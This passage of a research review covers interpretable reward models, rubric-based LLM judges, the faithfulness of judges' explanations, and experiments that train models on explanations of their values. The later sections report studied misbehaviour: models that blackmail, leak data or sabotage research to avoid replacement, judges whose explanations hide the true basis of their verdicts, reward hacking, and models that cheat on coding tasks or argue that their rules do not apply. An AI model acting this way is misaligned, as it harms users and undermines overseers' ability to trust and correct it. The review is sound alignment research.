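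A reward model could achieve such stability by responding less to everything, so Yang and colleagues also tested a change that should matter, replacing the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one. CausalRM gave the altered solution a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the standard model. Policies optimised against CausalRM also solved more problems from the training sources, 74.0% compared with 67.8% for the standard model and 72.5% for the best alternative in the main comparison.

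It is less clear why the method separates good reasons from spurious features. The planted phrase helps to predict the choices in the training data, so the Bradley–Terry loss rewards the network for keeping it in the shorter list, while the second head pushes it out of the longer one. Neither the loss nor the second head distinguishes reasons from features that only correlate with the choices. Yang and colleagues prove that the reasons can be recovered in principle, but the proof assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and that the learned list stays the same across them. The training loss does not compare environments.

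The limits on information may account for much of the result. Without them, accuracy on dialogue from the same sources with the planted phrase fell from 70.6% to 46.0%. Whatever the explanation, developers can't tell from the two lists which features the model ignores, so they still have to test it for each feature they care about.

### A reward model with readable weights

Zhang and colleagues built SARM, a reward model they train in two stages. Developers can see its individual weights because its score is a sum of autoencoder features, each multiplied by a coefficient.

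In the first stage, they train the autoencoder on a language model's hidden states from about a billion tokens of ordinary web text. They take the hidden states from halfway through the network and use only the one at the last token of each sentence, since it is more likely to represent what the whole sentence is about.

In the second stage, they discard the upper half of the language model, add the value head and train the shortened network on about 80,000 preference pairs. The autoencoder's encoder stays fixed, but the layers below it keep changing during training, so a feature may come to respond to different texts. This is why it matters that GPT-4o described the features using texts that activated them in the finished reward model.

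The readable design did not reduce accuracy. The version made from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest score in a comparison of models from 2025 or earlier. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored 72.3. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the trained features help. Versions made from a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2.

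### Editing a safety weight

To change what SARM rewards, a developer multiplies a feature's coefficient w by a constant c. If the feature's activation is z, then

new score = old score + (c − 1) × w × z.

If a feature has a coefficient of 0.5 and an activation z of 2, doubling the coefficient adds 1 point to the score. If the feature is inactive, z is zero and the score doesn't change. The edit is therefore more selective than a general bonus for safe-sounding responses.

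Zhang and colleagues found the feature whose activation best distinguished chosen from rejected responses in a set of safety questions, and multiplied its coefficient by a constant. On RewardBench 2, this clearly raised the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed the distribution of all other scores.

The experiment shows that the edit moves scores in the intended direction, but the researchers did not report whether the model then chose safe responses more often. That depends on the gap between the scores of the two responses to each prompt. The "other" scores combine rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to other kinds of prompts, so a rise in the scores of some unsafe responses could be hard to see in the overall distribution.

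A developer also needs to know what the feature represents, which its label may not fully describe. Feature 60427 is labeled "Ethical considerations" and has a positive coefficient, but one of the published texts that activated it was a plain offer to help with any other questions. Doubling this coefficient might reward respect for privacy, but it might also reward a polite closing line, which would be much easier for a policy to produce.

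Other labels have similar problems. "Derogatory and offensive" covers a joke about three nationalities in a bar as well as advice to live frugally and use aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder may learn features that don't match human concepts, and that some features may need further analysis.

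A developer can therefore use the labels to find a feature to edit, but needs more evidence to justify the edit. Before changing feature 60427, they could add the closing line to ordinary answers and measure how much the feature's activation rises. Afterwards, they could check how the edit changed the model's choices on safety questions and on unrelated ones, then briefly train a policy against the edited model to see what it exploits.

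### Finding names for a person's reasons

In all of these methods, developers decide what the model should count. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives part of that decision to the person whose preferences are being modelled. Its preference model is much simpler than an ordinary reward model and predicts one person's choices from fixed embeddings of the options, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights, so the researchers first look for a few dimensions that people are likely to care about.

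The method starts with 100 pairs of options, such as two films. For each pair, a language model suggests five reasons why someone might choose the first option and five for the second. It phrases each reason as a general taste, such as a preference for slow-building tension. It then groups the reasons into themes and condenses them into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. For films, the dimensions include emotional depth, humour and historical authenticity. For moral dilemmas, they include moral integrity, privacy and social harmony.

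Next, the language model judges which of two options has more of each quality, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into scores. A regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores for each dimension. If vₖ is the direction for dimension k, two options A and B differ on it by

uₖ = vₖ · (embedding of A − embedding of B),

and the chance that the person chooses A is

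σ(θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀).

The model now has only ten weights to learn, θ₁ to θ₁₀, and each has a name.

### Letting people amend the inferences

After each choice, the program can show the person what it infers about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. Someone who picks a comedy full of car chases over a quiet drama might read that they love humour and like action. In one tested version, people confirm or remove each statement. In the other, they choose one of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

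The program averages these responses for each dimension to form a second estimate of the weights, θ̄. A statement that the person removes counts as zero. The final weights minimise

Bradley–Terry loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖².

The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last one pulls them toward the person's corrections. A larger μ gives the corrections more influence relative to the choices. A person who chose the comedy for its humour can therefore stop the model from giving weight to the car chases, which the choice alone could not do.

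Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment with 450 people on moral dilemmas and another with 449 people on films. Each participant made 20 choices. In each experiment, a third of the participants saw no inferences, a third could confirm or remove them, and a third could choose a level. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other 19.

| Change to the model | Compared with | Gain on dilemmas (points) | Gain on films (points) |
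|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirm or remove | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Choose a level | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row uses a weak comparison, since random directions may miss most of what people care about. A stronger comparison used the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the weights readable did not reduce accuracy.

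The gains from corrections depend on choosing settings such as μ well. The figures in the table come from settings chosen after the experiment with other participants' data. With the program's original settings, the two kinds of correction added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 points on films. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. Corrections helped less as the model had more choices to learn from.

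It is uncertain how well the method would work for an assistant's responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 named dimensions of responses, including conciseness and clarity, but did not test them with participants. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, whereas ten dimensions captured about 15% of the variation between dilemmas or between films. A person can correct only the reasons that appear on the list, and the language model that writes the list may leave out reasons it rarely encounters.

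### Endorsement without better predictions

After the 20 choices, participants in the correction groups compared two profiles of their preferences, one based on their choices alone and the other on their choices and corrections. They preferred the corrected profile in both experiments, about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas. They also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate than the uncorrected model's, on pairs selected because the two models tended to disagree about them.

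For films, this approval had little connection with accuracy. People who could confirm or remove statements preferred the corrected profile, although their corrections did not improve predictions at all. The mismatch is wider than the table suggests, because participants judged profiles made with the original settings, and with those settings neither kind of correction significantly improved predictions about films.

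People may have approved of their profiles because they recognised what they had just told the program. Someone who has confirmed several times that they love humour will probably approve of a profile that puts humour near the top, so their approval adds little independent evidence that the weights are right. It might also reflect how people like to see themselves, since many would rather read that they value emotional depth than that they enjoy explosions.

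But predictive accuracy may be the wrong standard for some corrections. A person who keeps choosing violent films but wants to watch fewer of them could have a good reason to remove "You love action". The corrected model would predict their choices less accurately but might serve them better. Twenty choices per person are also a noisy test, especially of what someone would like to watch right now.

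Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to judge profiles a week later, when they are less likely to remember their answers. They could also include a profile that contains the person's own statements but assigns the weights at random. If people liked this profile as much as the real one, their approval would show only that they recognised the statements. A developer who uses endorsement to decide whether a correction worked would need a comparison like this, and a record of whether people were more satisfied with the corrected model's later recommendations.

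## Giving a model reasons for its values

A label records which response someone chose but not why, so a reward model has to infer the reasons. Developers can instead put the reasons into words. Some build judge models that write criteria or an explanation before they choose a response. Others train an assistant on texts that explain why it should behave in a certain way. Either approach works as intended only if the model's judgments depend on the stated reasons.

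### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model is a language model that compares two responses in writing and then states which is better. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the written comparison identifies which qualities matter for the request and how much. For a programming question, the model might write that correct logic matters more than helpful comments. The weights can therefore change with every prompt, as in ArmoRM, but here they are written in ordinary language.

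Many of these judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for each request. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that the criteria may come from people, another model or the judge itself. The judge in *RightDiff* (2026) lists the differences between two responses and derives a rubric from them. It then compares the responses on each criterion before reaching a verdict.

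Developers also use rubrics to train policies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which each criterion has a weight, negative for undesirable properties. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the answers into a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric for a report on a company's factories gives 5 points for covering every factory, 3 for including output figures and −2 for padding. A padded report that covers every factory but has no figures gets 3 of the 8 available points, a reward of 0.375.

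Anyone can read these weights and change them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than policies trained on a judge's direct ratings. But the −2 applies to the judge's answer to the question about padding, so if the judge mistakes a detailed report for a padded one, the rubric will penalise detail.

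A written principle can also replace retraining. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to rank responses by a written principle, such as a preference for concise language. They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. The judge ranked 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 63% to 71% for three ordinary reward models. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, and the full model scored 73.9% when its written reasoning was switched off. Other language models supplied the correct rankings for training and testing. People checked the test rankings, but the figures still partly measure agreement with how those models interpret a principle.

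### Changing a criterion

A judge that follows its rubric should change its verdict when a criterion's meaning changes, but not when the criterion is only reworded. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, tested this on 398 pairs of responses. Their judge replaces the written evaluation with a sequence of internal states about one-ninth as long. For each pair, they used the original rubric, a version with one criterion paraphrased, and a version with that criterion changed to favour a particular response. Changing the criterion to favour a response moved the judge's preference by 4.58 log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference.

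Yuan and colleagues then kept the original rubric in the prompt but replaced the judge's internal states with ones it had produced when given the edited rubric. The judge's preference still shifted, so the criterion affects the verdict through the intermediate steps of the evaluation.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker response from Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model with no special training as a judge. The model judged whether answers to medical questions met a criterion. When the researchers reversed the criterion, its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one language model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite, for example by neither recommending nor discouraging a visit to a doctor. However, the judge also changed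 its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that did not.

The numbering of a rubric can affect the scores a judge gives. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests judges on rubrics with reversed numbering, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5, while every definition stays the same. Once converted back to the original scale, the scores should match those from the original rubric as closely as two runs with the original rubric match each other. The size of the discrepancy varied across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, but every judge was affected to some degree.

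A language model that judges responses by a rubric can be misled by a bad one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had language models write rubrics and then use them as judges. Most of the rubrics barely affected the verdict. They then had GPT-5 rate rubrics for 300 difficult pairs of responses. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with the highest-rated rubrics and 49.3% with the lowest-rated. Some difference was to be expected, because GPT-5 based its ratings partly on whether a rubric distinguished the correct response from the incorrect one. Still, the result shows that this judge responded to the content of its rubrics.

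Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to decide whether rubrics were helpful or misleading, and to ignore the misleading ones. Training both the judge and the model that wrote the rubrics raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 81.3% to 87.8%. The judge could now reject a stated criterion, although it had learned which ones to reject from the labels in a preference dataset.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

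Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding correct verdicts. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected reward is then the probability of a correct verdict. Two models with the same probability earn the same expected reward, whatever explanations they write. The explanations are therefore underdetermined, like the weights in the earlier example where every correct answer cited a source.

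*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model making the same choice as human experts for different reasons. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but it praised the emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, and it never checked their length. The larger o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons.

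Wang and colleagues measured what share of the experts' reasons appeared among a judge model's five main reasons. The best of the 19 models they tested reached only about 40%. People who prefer the same response may disagree about why, so a good judge need not reach 100%. Training a judge on verdicts alone lowered the share, but training that also rewarded it for matching the experts' reasons raised the share from 25% to 37%.

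In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different measure. They had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations and decide whether a judge's explanation contained the same essential reasons. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
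| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

The first two judges are almost equally accurate, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving on tests of general ability. The policy trained with RRM-32B earned more and more reward while its test results collapsed. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the policy exploiting the superficial features behind RRM-32B's verdicts. This is plausible, but the judges differ in other ways too.

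Sun and colleagues score an explanation without a reference explanation, by checking whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether the claims are enough to support the verdict. They then train the judge to prefer the better of two explanations that reach the same correct verdict. For a judge based on Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench to 76.2%, compared with 73.5% for training on verdicts from the same data source.

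### Whether the reasons drive the verdict

A judge could write an excellent explanation and still have chosen the response for its length. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change a feature that should not matter and check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions that feature.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to the two responses in each pair, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Two other models mentioned the date in about half of their explanations of factual answers. A recent date may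 be a fair reason to trust a factual answer, but then the explanation should mention it. The study used 100 pairs from each dataset, and the models it tested are no longer among the most capable.

The order in which a judge writes things down can affect its judgment. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small language models pairs of equivalent summaries, with false labels for the kind of system that had written each. When they revealed the true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Asking the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped; they still changed 76% to 82%.

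The researchers then required the judges to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before scoring. The judges could not change the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them. Under these rules, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. They also declared more ties, which may explain part of the improvement.

Criteria without fixed notes increased the judges' bias toward longer summaries. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of the summaries, 9% to 14% of verdicts moved toward it if the judges had only criteria, compared with 4% to 11% if they had none. With fixed notes, at most 2% moved. A criterion such as completeness may let a judge justify its preference for length.

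A model's hidden states can also show whether it reached its answer before giving its reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict language models' answers from their hidden states before the models wrote any reasoning. Shifting the hidden state along a probe's direction could change the answer, and the model sometimes then invented facts to support the new answer. These experiments did not involve judges, but a judge that writes its explanation before its verdict could also decide before it starts writing.

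The most direct check is to edit the stated feature and score the responses again, as He and colleagues did for ordinary reward models. A developer could test a generative judge's explanations this way before relying on them as evidence of which features affect its scores.

### Explaining values to an assistant

Researchers have also tried to change what a model values by training it on explanations. The main experiments used assistants, not separate reward models, but training either kind of model involves a similar ambiguity. Examples of good behaviour may fit several sets of values, just as human choices may fit several weightings, and an explanation could help determine which the model learns. A generative reward model could go through the same training as an assistant, and an ordinary reward model might inherit some of the effect from its base model, as it inherits other value differences.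 These experiments did not test either possibility.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and the usual training on examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, a text describing how its developers want it to behave and why.

The first test of the method used preferences about cheese. Two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable goods, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and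 cultural questions. Both effects were weaker when the model trained only on the documents.

In a more serious test, the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were simple conversations in which the assistant had no tools.

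Li and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that used only the first, supervised stage of deliberative alignment. That stage trains a model on examples of reasoning about the specification before answering. The table shows how often two Qwen models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
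| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so the comparison alone does not show that the explanations caused the improvement. The baseline also improved with more data, and on Qwen3-32B it caught up when the researchers increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, although a harder test might still show a difference between the methods.

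Li and colleagues ran a better test of explanations by holding the amount of training data constant. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into more detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions, so explaining values is not the only way to make rules generalise.

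Explanations did work better than subrules at preventing the models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% with rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

According to Li and colleagues, a related hypothesis partly motivates Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It holds that a model that understands why a rule exists should be able to work out what to do in a new situation, whereas one that knows only the rules will struggle in situations they do not address. The opposing hypothesis is that values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, so more explicit rules would work better. The comparison of specifications gives some support to both.

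*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports less encouraging results, mostly from one simple setting. This kind of training generalised inconsistently to behaviour the examples did not demonstrate, and a small amount of conflicting data in later training could override what the model had learned.

### Training on advice about hard dilemmas

Anthropic compared training its models on examples with training them on reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced the misalignment rate (how often the model took the harmful option) only from 22% to 15%.

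The researchers then generated new responses to such situations with added instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to leave important decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but its responses now included more ethical reasoning.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
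| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice in the last row is for people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant explains what they should do but takes no action itself. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on the test-like data, which suggests that it learned more than how to pass one test.

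The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of data preparation, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations. The earlier comparison isolates it better because the assistant avoided the harmful option in both sets of examples, but the added instructions could have changed more than the assistant's reasoning.

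Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Because that training reinforces what the documents teach, these experiments do not show whether the values would survive training that rewarded harmful behaviour.

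### When training rewards breaking the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. One gave no reasons. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the pro-American one. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

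The researchers trained a copy of the model on each constitution, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded these models and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on constitutions reached 60% in the same number of steps, and by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. Rewarding them for following their constitution on other prompts slowed the increase, but they still reached 65%.

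The reasons made little difference. All three models became about equally harmful, and a model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks and tested only the models with assigned rules and value-grounded rules. Both learned to cheat at similar rates.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on constitutions argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". This suggests that they had not simply forgotten the rules. The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. Such arguments were about equally common with all three constitutions. Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

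Some effects of the earlier training lasted outside the behaviour the researchers rewarded. Models trained to cheat on programming tasks still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple writing tasks. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened. The value-grounded constitution justified every other rule by that preference. If that model had followed its rules for the stated reason, they might have weakened more than the same rules in the other models, but there was no clear difference.

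These results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who tested their models without later rewarding them for misbehaviour. Khursheed and colleagues used one small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference. Their value-grounded constitution also gave an unusual reason to avoid harm. An explanation of what the harm does to its victims might have had a different effect.

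### Would this count as revision from within?

A model's values can be revised from within even if people wrote the specifications and constitutions, as long as the change depends on what the model already judges or accepts. The cheese experiment shows that an explanation can determine which value a model learns. But the same method taught one copy to value affordability and the other to value America, so what each copy learned seems to have depended on what it read, not on whether the explanation agreed with its other judgments.

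In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote responses giving advice, compared them with the constitution and corrected them. The researchers then trained the same model on the corrected responses. The corrections therefore came from the model's own judgment, although Anthropic chose the standard and decided to train on them. Researchers could repeat the experiment with equally good rewrites from an unrelated model. If these worked just as well, the improvement would not depend on the model having made the corrections itself.

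Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The later Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. So a model can learn what its constitution says about Claude without fully adopting those views when it answers questions about itself.

A stronger test would extend the earlier comparison of two judges to training. Suppose two versions of a model both refuse the homework question about cyanide. The first already judges other requests by whether an answer would help someone do harm, and the second refuses anything that mentions a poison. Both then train on the same argument that the homework question is harmless. If the argument works through the model's existing judgments, the first version should change much more than the second. An equally fluent but irrelevant argument,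 such as that cyanide is a short word, should change neither version.

The researchers could then alter the facts so that an answer would help a poisoner. A model that had changed for the stated reason would refuse again, including in cases unlike its training examples. It should also keep refusing, without inventing a reason why the harm does not count, when later training rewards harmful answers to other requests.
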